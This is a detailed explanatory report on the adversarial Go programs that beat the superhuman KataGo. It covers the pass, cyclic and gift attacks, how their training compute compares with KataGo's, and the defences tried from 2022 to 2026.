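# The compute cost of beating the superhuman Go program KataGo

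## Before 2022: how KataGo was trained and how an adversary is trained against it

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. David Wu released it in 2019, and players use it as a sparring partner and to analyse their games. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at FAR AI (a non-profit that works on AI safety), MIT and UC Berkeley trained other programs solely to defeat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best of these won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The same program loses to human amateurs. The result bears on whether an AI system with excellent average performance is also hard to defeat when an opponent targets it specifically, and whether finding a way to defeat such a system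 takes fewer resources than preventing the defeat.

### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes its stones. Playing well depends mostly on judging, many moves ahead, which groups can avoid capture.

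A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones enclose. In the games discussed here, White receives 6.5 extra points to compensate for moving second.

At the end of a game, human players normally agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. KataGo's matches against the adversaries used a variant of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, under which software does the counting and removes doomed stones only from inside groups that it can prove safe. Elsewhere, a single doomed stone can keep a whole region of empty points from counting for either player, because the region no longer borders only one colour. A player who passes before capturing such stones can therefore lose a game that a human referee would have awarded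 them. KataGo had trained on these rules among others, and Wang and colleagues switched off its optional features for human-style play, so mismatched settings do not explain its losses.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and gives two main outputs. The policy output is a probability for each possible next move. The value output is an estimate of the chance of winning. A program can play from the policy output alone, which Go programmers call playing without search.

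Normally KataGo also runs a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position with the network, adds it to the tree and starts again from the top. Each such step is a visit. On its own turns within the tree, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

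Here V(c) is the average value estimate over the positions examined below move *c*, P(c) is the policy output's probability for that move, N is the number of positions examined from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number examined below *c*, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates so far. The second favours moves that the policy output rates highly but the search has examined little. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest result, to model an opponent trying to make KataGo lose. When the visits run out, KataGo chooses its move at random, giving a higher probability to candidates that received a larger share of the search.

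KataGo trains by playing games against itself using the same search. After each batch of games, its network learns to make its policy output resemble the search result and its value output match the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next searches better, and those searches supply better training targets. Wu added extra outputs to give the network more to learn from each game. They predict, among other things, which player will end up owning each point of the board, and KataGo ignores them when choosing moves.

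### How strong it is

The main victim in the experiments was the strongest KataGo network of June 2022. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten games in eleven. Without search, the network rates about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. This roughly agrees with results on the Go server KGS, where a slightly older network playing without search ranked among leading European players. The estimate rises to about 3,063 with 8 visits and to 4,500 with 512 visits. The best human at the time was rated 3,845. KataGo's rating grows by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of visits, so by these estimates it overtakes the best human between 64 and 128 visits.

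The estimate depends on a long chain of comparisons. It starts from ELF OpenGo, an older program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and assumes that this program would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. Statistically, 20 straight wins support a win rate of only about 83%. Using that figure would lower every rating by about 120 points, roughly half the gain from doubling the number of visits. This could change the number of visits at which KataGo is estimated to become superhuman, but it hardly matters for a victim with thousands of visits.

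In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match where he received a two-stone handicap (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). Press accounts describe no known exploit. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a territorial strategy that avoided fighting, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes a plan to protect the lead of about 17 points that two stones give.

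### Earlier attacks on game-playing programs

There were decent reasons to expect a program like KataGo to be hard to exploit. Self-play pits the network against an opponent that profits from its mistakes, so easy exploits should turn up during training and disappear. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can fail to converge in games with cycles like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argued that games such as Go contain fewer of these cycles as the players get stronger.

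A program's exploitability is how much better a perfect counter-strategy would score against it than a perfect player would score against another perfect player. Researchers can compute this exactly for some small games, but not for Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. Instead, they can train an opponent against the program and measure how well it does, which gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

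In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave and colleagues trained an agent to beat simulated robots in physical contests. The agent acted in the same environment as its victim, under the ordinary rules, whereas earlier attacks on such systems had mostly tampered with what the victim observes. It often won just by causing the victim to make small changes to its actions. The victims played below human level, however, so the experiments did not show whether a very strong program would lose the same way.

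Timbers and colleagues came closer in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Their victim was a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. The trained opponent won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The significance of the 65% depends on how strong the replica is at 800 visits, and no one had tested it against humans. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength using three different reference players, and the estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. Outsiders could not test the replica themselves because it was proprietary. By contrast, anyone can download KataGo, and there is no serious doubt that it is superhuman with enough visits.

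### Training an adversary

In the attack on KataGo, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player. The attacker has gray-box access, which means they can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights, the numbers set during training. KataGo also stays fixed throughout the attack, which makes it an easier target than an opponent that keeps learning. These conditions hold for anyone who runs their own copy of a released program.

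Wang and colleagues built the adversary from KataGo's training code, including its hand-designed input features and extra outputs. They started from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the gray-box condition and tended to produce another good Go player. The adversary's network is much smaller than its main victim's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40.

The adversary trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. Its network learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo, and the aim is to find moves that KataGo answers badly.

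The adversary's search also differs from ordinary self-play search, which predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. That is sensible when the opponent is a copy, but the adversary's network plays nothing like KataGo. So whenever the search reaches a position where the victim is to move, it runs the victim's network and samples a reply from that network's policy output. On the adversary's turns, it uses the formula given above, with averages that leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The adversary makes 600 visits per move.

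This search models a victim that plays without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at every simulated reply. This version predicts the victim far better, but it multiplies the adversary's compute by the victim's number of visits, because each simulated reply from a victim with 4,096 visits would need 4,096 visits of its own. They trained with the first version, which needs less compute, and the adversary had to learn from its games how a searching victim behaves.

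An adversary that starts as a random network loses essentially every game against a strong KataGo, so it gets little guidance on how to win. KataGo's extra outputs help somewhat, since the adversary can learn who ends up owning which points even from a lost game. A curriculum of progressively stronger victims helps more. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the adversary plays them from weakest to strongest, moving to the next one once it wins more than half its games against the current one.

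The first adversary trained against six KataGo networks, all without search, beginning with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. It learned to trick the victim into passing too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a hard-coded rule against premature passing, then trained a second adversary in 28 stages. It first faced eleven networks without search, starting with a very early, weak one. The network then stayed the same while its search visits rose to 2, 4, 8 and eventually 131,072, and the adversary now had to win 75% of its games to advance. This training produced the cyclic attack, in which the adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and the adversary captures it. Timbers and colleagues had also raised their victim's search step by step, but without the sequence of older networks.

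The curriculum requires more access than the formal threat model suggests. The search needs only gray-box access to the final network, but the early stages of the curriculum also need the weaker networks that came before it, which a company selling a closed program would have little reason to release. The attacker also got a very efficient training system for free. Both advantages come from KataGo being open source, and a count of computing time includes neither.

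### When a win counts as an exploit

Anyone with enough hardware could beat KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply, so a win proves little if the winner is just a better Go player. Wang and colleagues therefore track the adversary's computing time as well as its win rate.

To show that KataGo can be exploited with little compute, an attack must both use little compute and violate transitivity, the expectation that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best humans, and yet weak human players beat the adversary. General skill at Go cannot explain these results. Low compute alone is not enough evidence of an exploit, because somebody might find a more efficient way to train strong Go programs. KataGo itself overtook ELF OpenGo by playing better Go, with a small fraction of the compute. A non-transitive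 win that took enormous compute would still reveal a weakness in the victim, but would be little evidence of how easily an attacker could find one.

There is fairly direct evidence that even a novice can beat the adversaries. In the team's published game records, *Human games*, Tony Wang, a co-author and a novice at Go, beats the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary twice by more than 250. The team also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The test has one flaw, which is that the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies when its opponent was human. Wang and colleagues doubt that a correct model of the human would have made the adversary play well, because it transfers poorly even from one KataGo network to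 another, but they did not try one.

Training compute is measured in V100 GPU-days. One GPU-day is the work that one Nvidia V100, a chip common in data centres, does in a day, so ten V100s running for three days make 30 GPU-days. The compute ratio is the GPU-days used to train the adversary divided by those used to train its victim. A ratio of 14% means that training the adversary took 14 GPU-days for every 100 that went into the victim. The adversary's total includes the compute used to run the frozen victim in the training games, which grows in proportion to the victim's visits. It excludes the compute the finished adversary uses to play.

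## 2022–2023: what the attack cost and what KataGo had cost

### The pass attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper, made the first attack on KataGo public in November 2022. This pass attack tricks KataGo into passing too early. The adversary settles one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the regions that still contain the adversary's stones.

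Training this adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the June 2022 network playing without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to evaluate such positions.

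Some critics replied that KataGo had lost only on a technicality. In the LessWrong thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a commenter argued that KataGo would have won under the rules humans use, but later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first appeared. In a Reddit thread named after the paper, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, suspected that the attack exploited how the rules were documented and implemented more than the network itself. Adam Gleave, a co-author of the paper, replied by quoting the original KataGo paper's statement that self-play used a form of Tromp–Taylor rules.

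The objection is partly right. KataGo did train on the rules under which it lost, but David Wu told the team that they made up only "a few %" of its training data, or 10–20% counting rule sets whose differences should not matter here. Search also removes most of the weakness. In the November 2022 version, the team reported that the adversary won 54% of games against KataGo with 64 visits, which would be close to the level of the best humans. When the team repeated the tests with settings closer to real matches, the adversary won only 15.3% of games against KataGo with 8 visits and could not exploit it at 32 or more. The pass attack therefore beats a program of roughly weak professional strength, but not a superhuman one.

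A patch was easy to write. It forbids KataGo to pass while it still has legal moves outside territory it can prove safe. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against the patched KataGo. However, the patched KataGo plays on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents, and it sometimes has to make a harmful move when it should pass. This happens in a seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The team trained one adversary that learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

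### The cyclic attack

Training against the patched KataGo led to the cyclic attack. It wins by capturing a large group, so the dispute about scoring no longer matters.

Pelrine, who had by then joined the team as its Go expert, analysed a typical game for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary opens so badly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. Around move 20, the adversary starts building a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually join into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with simple moves that even someone with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring.

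According to Wu, the network judges a group's safety by passing information along its stones. In a ring, the information can return to its starting point without the network detecting it. The network then counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Such rings are rare in normal play, so self-play does little to correct the error.

The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 95.7% of its games against the patched one. It beat the original without ever training against it, so the patch did not cause the weakness. It also won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 25 games against KataGo with ten million. The last figure is imprecise because 18 wins in 25 games are consistent with a true win rate from about 51% to 88%.

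The reported win rate rose between versions of the paper because the team spent more compute on the same method. In the second version, the main adversary had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, and it won 77.6% of its games against KataGo with 2,048 visits. For the third version, the team evaluated an adversary that had continued training against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and it won 97.3%.

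### Whether more search protects KataGo

At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used 80,000 visits per move when it beat top professionals. Even if deeper search did stop the attack, it would be impractical for most users.

Deeper search helps somewhat. Pelrine selected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the move that lost the game. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight. But these positions came from games against an earlier adversary that had trained only against shallow search. The fully trained adversary sets traps that take longer to close. On average, it could capture the ring 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary, so KataGo has to search further ahead to detect the danger. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions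 from games it had lost with a million visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary also lost some games through its own mistakes. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had a winning position before it let the ring escape. Its search models KataGo as playing without search, so it can miss a defence that KataGo's search will find. When the team simulated KataGo's replies with 100 visits each, the adversary found the right move in three of the five positions. This would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the million KataGo was using.

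### Counting the attacker's compute

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary on four types of GPU. They measured how fast each type generated training games and used those speeds to convert the GPU time into V100 GPU-days. One day on an A6000, for example, counts as 1.704 V100 GPU-days.

| GPU | Days used | V100 GPU-days (rounded) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 66 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 594 |
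| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 852 |
| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 711 |
| Total | | 2,223 |

Generating games used most of the training compute, so it is sensible to convert between chips by how fast they generate games. Comparing them by theoretical speed or rental price would give a somewhat different result.

### Counting KataGo's compute

KataGo's total is less certain because much of its training was crowdsourced, with contributors running games on their own hardware. Good records exist only for the earlier part, which KataGo's developers call the third major run. It used 28 V100s for 14 days, then 36 for 24 days, then 46 for 119 days:

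14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 V100 GPU-days

Wang and colleagues estimated the rest from the number of data rows, the individual training examples from self-play. The third major run had produced about 1.23 billion rows, and the June 2022 network had trained on about 2.90 billion, or 2.36 times as many. Multiplying the third run's 6,730 GPU-days by this factor gives 15,881 GPU-days. The attack used 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of that.

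"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes 15,881 as a lower bound because the crowdsourced rows probably took more compute to produce than the earlier ones. The third major run began with small networks, whereas the crowdsourced run used only large ones and searched more deeply. The main uncertainty is KataGo's cache, which stores network evaluations for reuse and typically reduces the compute needed for a search by 20–50%. If the crowdsourced run benefited from the cache much more than the earlier run did, 15,881 could be too high.

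In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) recalculated KataGo's training compute. They based their estimate of compute per row on the last 118.5 days of the third major run, leaving out the early phase, which used less compute per row. In those days, the run used 5,451 GPU-days to produce about 761 million rows with large networks, or about 7.2 GPU-days per million rows. They added 25% because the crowdsourced run searched more deeply, which raised the estimate to about 9.0. At that rate, the 1.67 billion crowdsourced rows took about 14,950 GPU-days. Adding the original 6,730 gives a total of 21,681, which lowers the ratio of the attack's compute to KataGo's to about 10%.

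The second estimate is probably better, because it compares large networks with large networks. The 25% is rough and may be too low, because KataGo's self-play mixes full searches with smaller ones, and the crowdsourced run increased visits by 50% in the full searches and 25% in the smaller ones. Adding 50% instead would put KataGo's total near 24,700 GPU-days and the ratio at 9%. All of these estimates put the attack at roughly a tenth of KataGo's training compute.

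### How the win rate grew with compute

The adversary was winning most of its games well before training ended. The table shows its win rate against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits at three points in training. The right-hand column divides the GPU-days at each point by the 2024 estimate.

| V100 GPU-days | Win rate | Share of KataGo's compute (2023 estimate) | Share (2024 estimate) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
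| 750 | 64.6% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| 1,206 | 94% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| 2,223 | 95.7% | 14.0% | 10.3% |

An attacker who only wanted to beat KataGo at 4,096 visits could have stopped after about half the compute. The rest raised the win rate at this setting by less than two percentage points. It may have helped more against deeper search, since the last stages of training used victims that searched far more deeply, but the table does not measure that.

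Beating KataGo when it played without search took far less compute. Tseng and colleagues put the first adversary version that could do this at 164 GPU-days, about 1% or less of the compute used to train KataGo. This version did not yet rely on rings. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many stones that KataGo could capture at once, and KataGo failed to detect that its own group was about to be captured. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, so most of the later compute went into finding an attack that works against search.

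Most of the compute used to train the adversary went to running the victim, which is why training took so much compute for so few games. The adversary trained on about 1.01 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million, but each game took about eight times as much compute on average, according to the 2023 estimate. Late in training, the victim examined thousands of positions before every move, whereas KataGo's self-play examined at most 1,500. Each of the victim's evaluations also ran KataGo's 40-block network, which takes nearly 50 times as much arithmetic as the adversary's 6-block network.

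The comparison therefore depends heavily on the unit. The same adversary used under 2% as many games as KataGo, about 5% as many training steps and 14% as much compute. The pass attack, which trained only against victims without search, used about 0.3% as many training steps as KataGo but only 0.13% as much compute. The November 2022 version of the paper gave the 0.3% as a share of compute, although it was calculated from training steps.

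### What the ratio leaves out

The 2,223 GPU-days cover one successful training run. They exclude the researchers' time and the other runs that led to it, such as early experiments against a slightly older KataGo network and the training of the adversary that exploited standoffs. Someone starting from nothing would also need to do some of this work. KataGo's total also leaves out Wu's research and the first two major runs. Including the omitted work on both sides could raise or lower the ratio.

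The attacker also had free and unlimited use of the trained KataGo. Against a closed commercial program, the team might have had to train an imitation of it first. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on simpler control tasks in which training such an imitation took tens of millions of steps, and they expect Go to need more.

Another problem is that the ratio depends on how long the victim trained. In 2019, a much earlier KataGo network beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training, less than a quarter of what the cyclic attack used. The June 2022 network's training compute looks large by comparison partly because its developers kept training it long after it had become superhuman. If they had trained it for twice as long and the attack had used the same amount of compute, the ratio would have halved.

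KataGo's developers used their compute to improve its general playing strength. They had not yet used any to resist this attack, because nobody knew about it. Their long, compute-intensive training process left a weakness that an attacker could find with about a tenth as much compute. This ratio does not measure how much compute it would have taken to remove the weakness, which requires comparing the attack with an actual defence.

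### Reusing the attack

Finding the cyclic attack took thousands of GPU-days, but Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then carried it out without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, UC Berkeley, 2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur, though a rank of 6 dan is far above that of an ordinary club player.

In Pelrine's method, the player first places a group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones. The player then encloses that ring from outside and makes its capture certain before KataGo reacts. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

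Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93%) against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. Pelrine also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo in the 2026 match. Pelrine also beat the standard KataGo with 100,000 visits. These wins show that the attack's success does not depend on the adversary's exact moves or on access to KataGo's network during the game. Pelrine is an expert who worked closely with the team, so it is unclear from these games how easily an average player could learn the attack.

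The trained adversary was much less reusable. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, another open-source program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, which may have hurt its results. These win rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to novices. On the Elo scale, someone who won 3.5% of games against the best human would rank among the world's top 250 players.

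Pelrine, by contrast, also beat Leela Zero by hand, with the program searching 100,000 visits per move. The weakness is evidently not unique to KataGo, although the adversary exploits it best against KataGo, the program it trained on. A person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent with little effort, but the adversary would probably need more training.

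## December 2022–2026: what each defence cost and what it cost to break

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence against the cyclic attack by adding positions with rings of stones to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues later tested this defence against new adversaries and built two more. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind large language models. New adversaries beat all three defences, but the compute they needed varied widely, and they did not always succeed when the defended program searched deeply.

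Most of these adversaries started as copies of an older one and were then fine-tuned (trained further) against the new victim. An attack's compute ratio includes the older adversary's training, while its marginal compute covers only the fine-tuning. The ratios below use the 2024 estimate of KataGo's compute. With that estimate, the ratio for the original attack is 10%.

| Victim | Attack | Win rate (victim's visits) | Compute ratio | Marginal cost (V100 GPU-days) |
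|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096) | 10% | 2,223 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% | 1,155 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% | 1,697 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% | 293 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% | 1,005 |
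| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% | 1,237 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% | 211 |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% | 409 |

### KataGo's own patch

Wu's patch starts a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions modelled on the cyclic adversary's games. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added other ring positions that Go players found online.

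The patch took time to work. In early 2023, Wu wrote in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the newest network had improved mainly in positions shortly before the capture, and was "probably still quite exploitable" by a player who made the capture inevitable much earlier. Wu expected later networks to learn these earlier positions gradually, working backwards from the capture. The original adversary's win rate eventually collapsed.

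Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original adversary against the May 2023 network, and it still won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against a series of KataGo networks released between August and December 2023, and it won 65% of games against the December network. This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original had varied its shapes. The team suspects that the patch had blocked other variants.

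In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training data, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The team went back to the May 2023 adversary and fine-tuned it against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the victim's total training compute, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, more oblong ring. It was still improving when the team stopped training.

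The marginal compute fell from 1,098 to 293 GPU-days probably because the longer run was inefficient, not because KataGo had become easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to a long curriculum and an unlucky early choice of variant. The 293-GPU-day adversary also did better against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games compared with 27%. Both runs built on an adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days. In *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI reported that attacking the defended programs took more compute than attacking the original KataGo. That is true of the total compute behind the cyclic attacks on Wu's patched networks, but not of the marginal compute.

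KataGo's training compute rose by about 18,400 GPU-days between the last unpatched network and the May 2024 network, but nearly all of this went into ordinary improvement. If 0.3% of the games started from ring positions, and those games took as much compute as any others, the patch used roughly 55 GPU-days. This leaves out the work of finding the positions. For the February 2024 update, much of that work came from two adversaries that together took about 2,800 GPU-days of marginal compute. The researchers disclosed the results, so KataGo's developers did not have to spend that compute themselves.

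### The gift attack

One of those two adversaries won without a ring. Tseng and colleagues had started its training from the early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping to find a different attack.

The attack exploits superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo can play a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would normally take one stone back immediately, but here superko forbids it. The adversary uses the extra move to save a group that it had almost certainly lost. The mistake is hard to explain, because KataGo's network receives the moves that superko forbids as part of its input, and the sacrifice would gain nothing even without the rule. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions too.

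The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but its win rate dropped sharply above 1,024 visits. KataGo only has to search a few moves ahead to detect the danger. Extra search helps less against a cyclic attack, because the decisive mistake can come many more moves before the capture. After Wu's February 2024 update, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

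*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine also tried to repeat these attacks by hand. The gift attack worked when KataGo used a single visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The version with the larger ring worked on the third attempt against the same network at 4,096 visits. The attack that needed the least additional compute against an official KataGo network was also the easiest of the three for a person to reuse.

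### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patch relied on positions that people had collected by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether training KataGo directly against one adversary after another would make it robust. They started from the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. When KataGo's results stopped improving, the team froze it and fine-tuned the adversary against it.

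In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

By this measure, patching a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one, but the defender needs to know the attack first. To train the final network, the team needed eight rounds of attack as well as the original adversary. Including those, the defence took about 6,600 GPU-days, nearly all of it for finding attacks. That total is 30% of the compute used to train the June 2022 network.

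The factor of 18 also depends on the team's choices. They stopped several attacks early to save compute, and they estimate they could have skipped 420 GPU-days of the fourth attack. The first attack took 703 GPU-days because of a poor configuration, but they counted only the 238 they estimate an efficient run would have taken. The exact factor therefore means little, but these choices can't explain so large a gap.

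No defended network was trained against the ninth adversary, which won 42% of its games against the final network even at 65,536 visits. Its compute ratio of 26% is high because it counts the compute used to train the original adversary and in all eight earlier rounds. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or 3.6% of the victim's total. The lower figure applies only to an attacker who already has the eighth adversary, which an outsider would not have.

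The two fresh adversaries better indicate how an outsider would fare, because they trained without access to the networks from the earlier rounds. One started from the early version of the original adversary and won over 60% of its games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days in total. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo. The new adversary builds a ring with loose connections and leaves many of its own stones open to capture. At the critical moment, KataGo protects a connection instead of capturing one of those stones, and loses the whole ring.

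At 4,096 visits, however, this adversary won only 4% of games, and its progress had stalled after a total of 1,401 GPU-days. The second fresh adversary, which started from the finished original, won at most 5%. The undefended KataGo lost 97% of its games at the same setting. Nine rounds of training therefore made a deeply searching KataGo much harder for a fresh adversary to beat.

It is less clear that they removed the weakness. The ninth adversary shows that some strategies beat the final network at high visits, and the fresh adversaries may just not have found them. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search, so a stalled run is weak evidence of how much more compute an attacker would need. At 512 visits, the final network is superhuman but still loses most of its games to each fresh adversary.

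The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against. Wu had patched that network separately, using different positions. An attacker can therefore sometimes reuse an attack on another defended program without further training.

The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network rated 107 Elo points below the June 2022 network and lost 66% of the games between them. KataGo gains more than that from doubling its visits, so a user could make up the difference with more search. KataGo's official networks kept getting stronger during Wu's patching, but ring positions made up a far smaller share of their training.

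### Changing the network

Wu had long suspected that the weakness came from the type of network. In the forum thread that RobertJasiek started, Wu recalled finding the same errors in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in 2020 or 2021, before anyone had built an attack on them. All these programs use convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it has to pass along a group step by step. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

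Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays just below the best human at 32,768 visits and slightly above at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

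The compute ratio of 467% mostly reflects how little the transformer had trained, rather than how robust it was. The adversary had inherited 2,223 GPU-days of training against a program trained with almost 40 times as much compute as the transformer. Its additional training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, which is less than most of the other attacks took. But that was still 73% of the transformer's own training compute, a far higher share than for any other victim. More training might not have made the transformer more robust, since it became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it grew stronger.

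The team also tested the transformer on one position on an 11 by 11 board, where Black was winning and White had a ring. With 512 visits, the program gave White an 80% chance of winning on average. When the team changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The ring evidently caused the error, even on a small board, but the program evaluated the original position correctly with 2,048 visits.

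So convolution alone cannot explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself rarely meets an opponent that tests its blind spots. They did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers and has shown some promise as a defence. The team first released this work in 2024 as a defence against adversarial policies. They compared a ResTNet with a convolutional network of the same number of blocks, using 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. The estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% for ResTNet and 70% for the convolutional network. ResTNet also won more games against a set of KataGo networks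 (61% compared with 54%), so the added robustness did not reduce playing strength.

Like the early results for Wu's patch, this test measures only resistance to an old attack. The May 2024 KataGo cut an old adversary's win rate from 65% to 3% and then lost to a new adversary. Both 19 by 19 networks in the comparison learned from a million games between strong human players. If self-play causes the weakness, their results may not apply to a program trained by self-play, like KataGo.

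### Why the patches do not generalise

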